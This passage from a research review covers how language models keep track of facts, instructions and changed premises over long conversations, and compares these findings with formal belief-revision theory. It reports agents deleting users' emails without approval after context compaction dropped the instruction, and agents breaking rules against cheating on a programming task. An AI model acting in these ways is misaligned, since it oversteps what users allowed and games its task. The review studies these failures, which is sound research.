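These scores show progress at following many links through a huge input. But each point in GraphWalks has an exact label that the model can match, so the test is weak evidence of how models would handle the wheelchair question. Small models still do poorly when there are no matching words. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, a November 2026 paper, Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on the NoLiMa test at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. Adjusting how the model represents position raised those scores to 38.0% and 8.3%.

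### Using a statement after finding it

A model may find everything it needs in a long text and still use it badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by inserting essays between the facts at the start and the question at the end. They separately asked the model to recite the facts and the question. With general-knowledge problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 word for word, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

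The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without the spaces, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it repeats all the facts and works out that x2 is 100, but then answers that x3 can't be found because x2 is unknown.

Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added up variables perfectly but lost 7 percentage points on maths word problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

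The amount of text and the distance between the facts and the question both seem to affect accuracy. Du and colleagues blocked two small open models from attending to the filler, leaving only the facts and the question, which were still 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy fell by between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task, so competition for attention can't explain the whole effect. Distance can't explain all of it either, because accuracy also fell, by up to 20%, when the blank spaces came first and the facts came right before the question.

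Du and colleagues found that models solve problems more accurately when they first copy out the relevant facts, then work from a new request containing only those facts and the question. On maths problems at 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-text test. Ana's assistant could do the same by listing what she has said about money before it recalculates the budget. The method is similar to the fresh start that Laban and colleagues recommend, and it depends on the model copying out the right facts.

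### Obeying an instruction many turns later

The assistant needs some of the facts Ana states, such as the number of guests, only occasionally, but an instruction such as "check with me before you book anything" applies at every later turn, even if she never repeats it.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured how well models keep to such instructions over 50 turns. A simulated user asked everyday questions and set rules for the replies, such as using no pronouns. A model judge checked each reply against all the rules in force. Across 11 models, the share of replies that followed them fell between the first turn and the last:

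| How the user gave the rules | Average fall |
|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, then two more added | 63% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% |

The third figure is high partly because the models had one rule to follow at the start and three at the end. But adding rules gradually also seems to hurt performance, since models given three rules one at a time did worse than models given all three together. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% when it had one rule throughout and 40% when the rules accumulated.

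When the user replaced a rule, accuracy on the new rule returned to about the first-turn level, then fell faster than it had before. Repeating an instruction should therefore help, though perhaps not for long.

In long conversations, models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a session about a faulty web application. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included the required incident number. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules.

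Gamage attributes the difference to attention. It may also arise because a model that writes the incident number in every reply can copy it from the previous one, while a model avoiding bullet points has no such example to copy. The final request was also for a long report, which encourages bullet points. The model followed the rules again after they were restated. An assistant's record of always greeting Ana by name is therefore poor evidence that it will remember not to contact the speaker directly.

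Models can also break an instruction that they can repeat correctly. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models a research brief with strict limits, then asked them over several turns to make their proposal more novel or add a component. After each of the first five turns, he asked the model to restate the limits in a separate copy of the conversation. After he corrected for answers that were cut short, every run with these requests passed the recall test.

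The proposals did much worse. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs that recalled the limits but didn't fully respect them was 7.9% for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the share ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The judges disagreed so much because most cases were borderline, and Opus usually rated a limit as stretched rather than broken. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

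If Ana keeps asking for a more memorable workshop, the assistant might therefore propose one that costs 2,300 euros even though it can still state her limit, so asking it to repeat the limit would not be an adequate check. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) recommends comparing each answer with the recorded commitments. In the paper's tests of smaller models, a program pointed out contradictions for the model to repair. After this step, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were answers that broke an earlier commitment although the record itself was consistent.

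### What compaction drops

Compaction adds another risk because it can remove earlier statements from the context, and the model can't use what is no longer there. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents usually compact when the context window is 90% to 95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that compact well before the window is full, to avoid the decline that comes with length.

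*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a lost instruction can cause harm. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it not to act until they said so. After 100,000 tokens, the system compacted the conversation, and the agent received a scripted message to continue.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the conversation was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. In 25 sessions, the summary kept the instruction not to delete emails without approval, and the agent broke it in 2 of them. In the other 75, the summary dropped the instruction, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting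 deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and repeating an instruction doesn't necessarily correct that kind of mistake.

Estimates of how much compaction loses vary widely. In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues added instructions to histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived in the summary. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' requirements survived in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues used mostly small open models, and built many of the histories by joining separate conversations, so an instruction might have little to do with what followed. Salle and colleagues also counted descriptions of what the user wanted built, which summaries seldom drop:

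| What the user specified | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

These figures cover a single compaction, and losses can accumulate because each new summary draws on the last. Salle and colleagues also gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Agents that broke the rules had started doing so before the first compaction, so the omissions don't explain why they began.

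For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task performance hardly depended on how early compaction began. Salle and colleagues suggest that agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, which contained the work but not the rules. A summary of Ana's conversation would probably keep Lisbon and the 20 guests, since the plan depends on them. It is more likely to omit "Don't pay a deposit without asking me", and Ana couldn't tell from a good-looking plan that this instruction was missing.

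Neither experiment measured whether summaries preserve who proposed something or whether the other side agreed. Evidence from memory stores suggests that such details are easily lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model, condensing saved notes kept claims but dropped the limits the source had placed on using them. Labelling each saved note with the authority it carried stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

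*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also suggests that instructions are lost because a conversation is rewritten, not because it is shortened. It bases this on a comparison in which agents did as well when the system replaced old tool results with placeholders as when a model summarised them. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original request, so neither could have lost the rules in it. Shortening without rewriting can be worse. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, almost none of the instructions from the first turn survived.

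### Keeping instructions outside the summary

Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to survive summarising. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept more instructions when the history was shorter, when the instruction came later, and when the user marked it as important. With one model and prompt, saying that the instruction was important and applied for the rest of the session raised its survival rate from 9.1% to 24.1%.

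A separate list worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages, copied out any lasting instructions, and added them to a list that the system attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. Wang and colleagues then asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which broke one of the user's instructions. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

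Such a list would work well for Ana's spending limit but would be less reliable for an agreement that spans two messages. If Ana replies "Yes, for this workshop" to the refundable-room proposal, the rule is in the assistant's message, which the small model doesn't read.

### Comparing ways to represent common ground

The benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval test recall across many sessions. Some of LongMemEval's 500 questions require the model to combine facts from several sessions, or to detect that a fact has changed or that the user never supplied the answer. People also refer back to things by their relation to something else, as Ana might by asking for "the café near the room we looked at first".

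*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests such references with 400 questions about recorded conversations. In these conversations, two people either tried to find each other in a set of rooms or looked for differences between two pictures. A question might ask for the colour of the sofa in the room with the television, when the speakers had mentioned several sofas. People answered 87.5% correctly in a validation test.

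The conversations fit within a modern context window, but the researchers restricted what the model could read, to imitate a longer history. They compared the full conversation with three substitutes:

- **Summary:** the model wrote a summary and answered from that.
- **Excerpts:** the system retrieved the three passages of seven utterances that best matched the question.
- **Structured record:** the model listed each object with its properties, its relations to other objects and who had mentioned it, along with a log of events. It then searched this record in several steps.

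These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four types of question and graded by another model:

| What the model could use | Finding each other | Comparing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 34% | 31% |
| Summary | 24% | 18% |
| Excerpts, matched by words | 21% | 5% |
| Excerpts, matched by meaning | 15% | 3% |
| Structured record | 31% | 17% |

Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that the structured record was the best substitute, but that holds only for the first task. On the second, it did no better than a summary because the model often merged the two people's similar pictures into one. The excerpts did badly on both tasks. An excerpt that mentions a sofa may omit which room it was in, since the speakers might have established that several turns earlier.

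Even with the full conversation, the model got only about a third of the answers right, so a large part of the problem existed before any information was lost. Adding worked examples and advice on keeping the speakers' information separate raised its scores to 51% and 48%. These are small models, and larger ones would probably do better.

The researchers also trained the model to write more useful records by rewarding it when another step used the record to answer correctly. Its records became less useful instead, and when the model could choose any format, accuracy fell almost to zero. The reward did not always reflect a record's quality, because a later step sometimes misread a good record, and the final answer sometimes happened to be right despite a poor one.

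## Formal rules for revising beliefs and tracking their reasons

When Ana writes that the workshop will be online, even an assistant with a perfect record of the conversation has to decide which earlier statements still hold. Her message contradicts only the statement that the workshop is in person. It doesn't mention the lunches, the room, the total or the date. Logicians have asked which changes of belief are rational in such a case. Computer scientists have built programs that store the reason for each conclusion and can withdraw the conclusion when the reason fails.

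### Belief sets and three kinds of change

The dominant theory of belief revision is called AGM, after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what someone believes as a belief set, K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. If K contains "the workshop lasts all day" and "if it lasts all day, everyone needs lunch", it also contains "everyone needs lunch".

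The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways in which K can change:

- **Expansion, K + p,** adds the statement p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Ana mentions that three guests are vegetarian.
- **Contraction, K ÷ p,** gives up p without adopting its opposite. Ana writes that she is no longer sure about meeting in person.
- **Revision, K ∗ p,** adds p and gives up whatever conflicts with it. Ana writes that the workshop will be online.

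The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". The assistant first stops believing that the workshop isn't online, then adds the belief that it is. The order matters because, in classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If the assistant added "online" while it still believed "not online", its belief set K would contain every statement, including that Ana has invited 9,000 people.

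### The postulates

AGM sets conditions that any rational change should meet, called postulates. These are the basic ones:

| Postulate | For revision | For contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | K ÷ p ⊆ K |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K |
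| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | |
| Recovery | | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p |

Closure requires the result of a change to be a belief set, and success requires the change to take effect. Inclusion requires the assistant to add no unrelated beliefs, and vacuity requires it to give up nothing when there is no conflict. Extensionality requires logically equivalent statements to produce the same result. Consistency requires the result not to contain a contradiction unless the new statement contradicts itself. Recovery requires all the assistant's old beliefs to return if it gives up p and later adds it again.

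Two supplementary postulates cover revision by two statements at once. Together they require revising by "p and q" to give the same result as revising by p and then simply adding q, provided that q doesn't conflict with the beliefs left after revising by p.

### Choosing what to give up

More than one revision can satisfy these postulates. Suppose the assistant believes that the workshop is in person and that no workshop can be both in person and online. When Ana writes "online", the assistant could give up the first belief and plan a video workshop, or give up the second and plan a hybrid event, with some people in the room and others on screen.

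AGM describes the choice as follows. K ⊥ p is the collection of the largest subsets of K that don't imply p, each of which is a way of giving up p with as little loss as possible. A selection function γ picks the best of them, and the result is whatever the chosen subsets have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six contraction postulates exactly when some selection function produces it in this way. The postulates therefore don't determine which subsets are best.

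Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are for explaining things and making decisions. The least entrenched go first, so a scientist would normally give up a single observation before a law of nature. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can consistently give up q and keep p. When the agent contracts by p, a belief q survives if

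p < (p ∨ q)

which means that "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Since "p or q" amounts to "if not p, then q", the test is easier to apply than it looks. "Twenty people are coming" survives the loss of "in person" if the assistant is more committed to "even if it isn't in person, 20 people are coming" than to "it is in person".

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory gives limited guidance on where such a ranking should come from. An assistant could start by ranking statements by origin, with what Ana said first, what it inferred second, and its default guesses last. The subject of a statement also matters, because Ana decides whether her workshop is online but may be as wrong as anyone about the price of lunch.

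The postulates also permit some very bad revisions. "Everyone will need lunch" doesn't contradict "the workshop is online", so they don't require the assistant to cancel the food. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they even permit an agent that responds to any contradiction by forgetting everything except the new statement and its consequences. Such an assistant would move the workshop online and forget Ana's spending limit. Logicians have added conditions that protect unrelated beliefs, such as the spending limit. But to drop the belief that everyone will need lunch, the assistant needs to know why it held that belief.

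### Belief bases and the dispute over recovery

A belief base is a list of the statements an agent holds independently. Everything else the agent believes follows from these statements, and the agent drops it if they no longer support it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief base contains both beliefs. Bob's contains the first, along with the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it, and he infers from these that she will vote for it. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

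An assistant whose notes read "workshop in person" and "lunch for 20" is in Abe's position. If it deletes the first note, it will probably still order lunch. If the second note instead reads "if in person all day, everyone needs lunch", deleting the first note also removes the lunches from the plan.

Belief bases also avoid recovery, the most disputed postulate. In one counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. Later, they learn from a reliable source that she had a child. Recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, though the only evidence for them was the novel.

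The cause is logical closure. Anyone who believes "Cleopatra had a son" also believes its trivial consequence, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Recovery requires this conditional to remain after someone gives up the belief that she had a child, so accepting that belief again also restores the belief that she had a son. In a belief base, the conditional is held only because it follows from the belief that she had a son, so it disappears along with that belief.

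Recovery has proved hard to remove from belief sets. It follows even from a weaker-looking condition, that an agent giving up p should drop only beliefs that contribute in some way to implying p. An alternative called severe withdrawal avoids recovery, but under it, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Either giving up the first belief would make her lose the second, or giving up the second would make her lose the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

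### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system explicitly stores the reasons for statements, called justifications. It works alongside a problem solver, the part of the program that contains knowledge of the subject and draws inferences. For each inference, the problem solver gives the system a justification that links the conclusion to the statements supporting it. The system labels each statement IN if it currently has support and OUT if it doesn't.

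As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, a justification in Doyle's system has two lists. It is valid when every statement on the first list is IN and every statement on the second is OUT. The second list lets the system record a default. For example, the justification for "lunch costs 30 euros each" could have "a caterer has quoted another price" on its second list, so the system would keep the guess only until a caterer quoted another price. Doyle called a statement an assumption if it currently depends on something being OUT, which describes an assistant's default guesses well.

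A statement also needs support that doesn't depend on the statement itself. If the assistant guesses a figure of 30 euros in one budget and copies it into the next three, the later budgets can't count as support for the figure. This rule keeps a guess from gaining credibility through repetition.

A statement is OUT when the system has no valid reason to rely on it, even if the statement is true. "Always book refundable rooms" and "never book refundable rooms" are both OUT because Ana never replied.

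### Relabelling the workshop

Here is the workshop plan with its justifications, before and after Ana's message:

| Statement | What would justify it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop is online | Ana chose it | OUT | IN |
| The workshop is in person in Lisbon | Ana chose it, and has not since chosen another format | IN | OUT |
| Everyone needs lunch | It is in person and lasts all day | IN | OUT |
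| Lunch adds 600 euros | Everyone needs lunch, 20 people, 30 euros each | IN | OUT |
| The room adds 900 euros | It is in person, and the room costs 900 euros | IN | OUT |
| The plan costs 1,500 euros | Lunch adds 600 and the room 900 | IN | OUT |
| 500 euros remain | The limit is 2,000 and the plan costs 1,500 | IN | OUT |
| 12 May is suitable | In person, speaker free, room free; or online, speaker free | IN | IN |
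| 20 people are coming | Ana said so | IN | IN |
| The limit is 2,000 euros | Ana said so | IN | IN |

When "online" becomes IN, it invalidates the justification for "in person", which goes OUT. The plan then needs neither lunch nor a room, so both amounts go OUT, followed by the total and then the remaining balance of 500 euros.

The date loses one justification and gains another. Each justification should include the meeting's format, because a room is necessary for a meeting in person but not for one online. If the assistant had recorded "the speaker is free and the room is free" as a single reason that always applies, it would have withdrawn the date as soon as the plan no longer relied on the room. If it had recorded the diary and the room as two separate reasons, each sufficient alone, it would have kept 12 May after this change, but it would also have kept that date if the speaker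 fell ill.

Relabelling removes the old total but doesn't supply a new one. The problem solver still has to work out whether an online workshop needs video software or a technician. Until it does, the assistant should treat the cost as unknown, not zero.

The 20 people and the 2,000-euro limit stay because the only recorded reason for them is that Ana stated them. She may have chosen 20 because the room seats 20, or set the limit with catering in mind, but a truth maintenance system can't detect a dependency that nobody recorded. Knowing her reasons would affect the invitations, so this is a good time for the assistant to ask about them.

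### Tracing a contradiction to its source

Justifications also let the system trace a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it. Suppose that, before Ana changed the format, the venue had sent a combined quotation of 1,740 euros for the room and lunch, contradicting the assistant's figure of 1,500. The system would follow the justifications for 1,500 back to its supports, including the venue's price for the room, Ana's number of guests, the in-person format and the guess of 30 euros. The format and the guess are assumptions in Doyle's sense, because the format rests on Ana not having chosen another and the guess rests on no caterer having quoted another price. If the system withdraws the guess, the problem solver can calculate that lunch must cost 42 euros per guest.

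When several assumptions contribute to a contradiction, Doyle's system picks one to withdraw, and its choice may be wrong. Here it could withdraw "in person" instead and conclude that Ana had changed the format, which would also remove the 1,500 euros. It can at least ignore assumptions that didn't contribute to the contradiction, and it records which combination failed so that it won't try that combination again. In de Kleer's example of a small search problem, trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations. Going back to the most recent choice after each failure takes 14, and records of dependencies could easily avoid eight of those.

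Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes alternatives hard to compare. For example, Ana might ask what the workshop would cost online before she decides. De Kleer's system solves this by labelling each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let P stand for meeting in person, O for meeting online and G for the guess about lunch. Treating the other facts as given, "the plan costs 1,500 euros" has the label {P, G}, and "12 May is suitable" has two sets in its label, {P} and {O}. The system also records that P and O can't both hold. A statement belongs to a plan if the plan's assumptions contain at least one of the sets in the statement's label.

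The assistant can then keep both plans available, and a contradiction affects only statements that depend on it. But the system does extra work to find every consistent combination, as de Kleer acknowledges, which is wasteful if Ana wants only one plan.

### Revision, update and history

So far, "in person" has simply been deleted, though it was true until Ana changed her mind. Katsuno and Mendelzon use "revision" for correcting beliefs about an unchanged world and "update" for changing beliefs because the world has changed.

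The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If somebody tells you there is a book on it, you can conclude that there is no magazine. If they tell you someone has just put a book on the table, you can't conclude that, because the magazine may have been there already.

One way to represent changes over time is to attach a time to each statement, so that ⟨p, t⟩ means "p holds at time t". When Ana moves the workshop online in the third week, the assistant adds ⟨online, week 3⟩ and keeps ⟨in person, week 1⟩. If she had written, "You misunderstood, it was always going to be online," the assistant would have replaced the earlier statement.

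Either way, the current plan is for an online workshop. The assistant should tell people who have already received invitations that the workshop has moved if this was an update, or that the invitation was wrong if it was a revision. The history also matters if the assistant has paid a deposit for the room, because the venue still has the money. An assistant that deleted everything about Lisbon would have no record of the deposit, so it wouldn't ask for the money back.

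### Repeated changes

The basic AGM postulates cover one change at a time, whereas Ana may change her mind repeatedly. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for a revision by p followed by a revision by q:

| Postulate | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | q implies p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q |
| DP2 | q implies ¬p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q |
| DP3 | K ∗ q contains p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q contains p |
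| DP4 | K ∗ q doesn't contain ¬p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q doesn't contain ¬p |

Under DP1, a more specific statement makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. "The workshop will be in the spring" adds nothing if Ana then writes "12 May". Under DP2, a statement that contradicts the previous one cancels it completely. DP3 and DP4 apply when the assistant hears p and then q. If q alone would lead it to believe p, it must still believe p (DP3). If q alone would leave p open, hearing p first must not lead it to reject p (DP4).

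Suppose Ana goes back to meeting in person a day after moving the workshop online. By DP2, the assistant should then have the beliefs it would have had if she had never mentioned the change. To recover them, it must have kept more than its current beliefs, which no longer include the lunches. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) therefore states these postulates for epistemic states, which determine a set of beliefs but can contain more than that set. A truth maintenance system similarly keeps the justifications for statements that are OUT, so when "in person" comes back IN, the lunches and the 1,500 euros do too, without recalculation.

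DP2 can also discard too much. Suppose Ana writes, "It'll be online, with 40 people", and later, "Let's meet in person after all". If the assistant recorded her first message as a single statement, the second contradicts it. Under DP2, the assistant then goes back to assuming 20 guests, although Ana never took back the 40. DP2 doesn't force this result if the assistant records the format and the number separately, which is a practical reason to divide long messages into small notes. Logicians still disagree about which rules for repeated revision are right.

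### Objections and replies

Success is the most controversial of the revision postulates because it requires the agent to accept the newest statement, however implausible. If Ana mistypes 20 guests as 200, an assistant that follows AGM must plan for 200. Non-prioritised revision drops this requirement. In semi-revision, the agent adds the new statement to its belief base and then restores consistency by giving up either that statement or some of the old ones. In screened revision, the agent rejects anything that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs. In selective revision, the agent accepts only part of the new information, so the assistant might conclude from "200" only that the number has changed and ask Ana for the new one. With each method, the agent still has to judge what is credible, and logic alone isn't enough to do that.

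Another objection is that nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs. Levi replied that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. This suits an assistant quite well, since Ana can hold the assistant to the consequences of the budget it gave her. But those consequences can still be hard to find. Almeida and Casals report that revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Trying every subset means checking 4,096 combinations for 12 statements and more than a billion for 30.

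Finite belief bases and recorded justifications make revision more manageable because the program can follow the links from whatever changed. It may still be sensible to stop before following every link. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an agent that spent all its effort making its beliefs coherent would never get anything else done. Ana's assistant should therefore check the booking it is about to make before it checks the colour of the name badges.

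AGM also has no degrees of belief: a statement is in K or it isn't. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, argues that entrenchment makes up for this only in a minimal way, because it guides revision but the theory seldom examines how the ranking itself changes. The main alternative is Bayesian updating, which gives each statement x a probability and changes it when the agent learns s:

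P′(x) = P(s and x) / P(s)

Suppose the assistant gives a 10% chance that Ana has decided to move the workshop online, and she then asks it for a video link. It estimates a 90% chance that she would ask for one if the workshop were online and a 10% chance if it were in person, perhaps for one absent guest. The probability that the workshop is online and she asks for a link is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total probability that she asks for a link is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the probability that the workshop is online rises to 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%. At 50%, the assistant should ask Ana rather than cancel the room, but AGM has no way to express that probability.

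Bayesian updating has trouble with the cases AGM handles best. After the agent learns s, its probability for s is 1, and further updating can't lower it. An assistant that treated "online" as certain could never go back to assuming that a meeting is in person. It could instead treat anything above 95% as settled, but if two statements each have a probability of 96%, the chance that both are true can be 94%, so the assistant could accept each statement but not the two together. For the same reason, a budget that combines a dozen fairly reliable figures can be unreliable. More elaborate models combine probabilities with full belief, though none has replaced AGM.

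Perhaps the most serious gap for conversation is that classical AGM describes a single agent. Its statements are about the world and, as Camargo notes, don't include facts such as "somebody told me that p". So the theory can't represent who proposed the refundable-room policy or what Ana thinks the assistant accepts. Thielscher and Son extend the postulates to several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. In one of their examples, an agent comes to believe a statement but still believes that the other agent rejects it. The assistant would be in a similar position if the venue wrote to tell it that the room was no longer free. It should change its own beliefs at once, but the news wouldn't be common ground until it told Ana.

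### Applying the theory to a language model

A language model has no belief set that anyone can inspect. What it treats as true depends partly on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and partly on the text in its context window. Hase and colleagues consider changes to the weights through model editing, in which researchers adjust a model so that it completes a sentence differently, for example by naming a singer's latest album. These researchers usually intend the rest of the model's knowledge to change accordingly, which makes editing a form of belief revision.

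Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems with this idea. Some come from belief revision itself. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should conclude that both are American, Canadian or something else. Other problems concern what a language model is. If it imitates the many people who wrote its training text, an edit may change how it represents one writer but not the others. If it is more like a database, keeping it consistent is the developer's job. A model can also express doubt through the probability it gives an answer or through a statement such as "I am 80% sure", and an edit to one may not affect the other.

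They also doubt that a few steps of further training would make a model revise its beliefs rationally, because training to predict the next word never required it to. To test this, they trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on statements about an invented world based on the public database Wikidata. In that world, some facts made others more likely, so a person who had studied at a school of architecture, for example, was more likely to be an architect. The researchers then edited facts such as where people had studied and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model given the same evidence.

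The edits worked every time, and facts about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question about the same person, the model answered correctly only 1% of the time. In one case, a woman's new university should have made "politician" her most likely occupation, but the model still rated "Hollywood producer" more likely. The edits didn't even lead the model to accept the edited sentence with "is true" added to the end.

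The model was tiny and had never properly learned what "and" and "not" mean, and the researchers tried only one editing method. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The experiment is also weak evidence about Ana's case, because her message changes the context but not the weights. An assistant that rereads the whole conversation could work out the consequences afresh, and experiments on withdrawn premises can test whether it does.

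Developers could also keep the reasons outside the model. In de Kleer's terms, the language model would be the problem solver, and an ordinary program would store the justifications and do the relabelling. The program would always withdraw the 1,500-euro figure when its reasons no longer held. But it treats each statement as a symbol with no meaning, so it depends on the model to report every reason correctly. If the model recorded the free room as the only reason for 12 May, the program would withdraw the date along with the room, even though the date still suits everyone.

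## How models respond when a premise is changed or withdrawn

In some experiments, researchers withdraw a premise and ask the model what still follows, to test whether it works out the effects of a message like Ana's. In others, a user replaces a detail or moves on to a different task.

Earlier work mostly tested models by adding premises. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduced one such test, Belief-R. For example, a model might be told that a student has an essay to finish and that, if she has one, she will study late in the library. It concludes that she will study late. It is then told that she will study late if the library stays open. This suggests that the library may be shut, so the model should no longer treat its conclusion as certain. In other cases, the new premise gives no reason to doubt the conclusion. Belief-R never withdraws a premise, so it can't show whether a model keeps the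 right conclusions after losing one of the reasons for them.

### Withdrawing a reason

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question from a list of facts and rules. The user then withdrew part of the list and repeated the question, with the whole conversation still in context, including the model's first answer. Each withdrawal was a contraction, since the user stopped asserting a statement without denying it. If E₀ is the original evidence and R the part withdrawn, the model should answer from

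E₁ = E₀ \ R

which is everything in E₀ except R.

In the researchers' simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one item, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws "B has priority". The answer is still B, but now because B has the highest score. In a matching item, they swapped B's score with another candidate's, so that withdrawing B's priority should change the answer.

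The test covered ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models almost always chose correctly before a premise was withdrawn. Afterwards, they chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always switched to the better of the other two candidates would get every changed answer right and every unchanged one wrong. OLMo-3-7B came very close to this, with 98.9% of changed answers right and 0.2% of unchanged ones. Qwen3-14B scored 100% and 17.1%. But when the answer hadn't changed, Qwen3-32B kept it 97.8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 91.1%, so not all models have this problem, and size alone doesn't explain it.

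The researchers also adapted three existing datasets:

- **bAbI:** Mary moved to the kitchen, then to the garden. If the user withdraws the first report, she is still in the garden. If the user withdraws the second, she is in the kitchen.
- **FOLIO:** Every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher. "Milo is an animal" survives the loss of the premise about Anna but not the loss of "Milo is a cat".
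- **ProofWriter:** Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. She must still be quiet if the user withdraws only "Anne is blue".

The table gives average accuracy for the ten models. In the last two columns, the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

| Dataset | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
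|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and score | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
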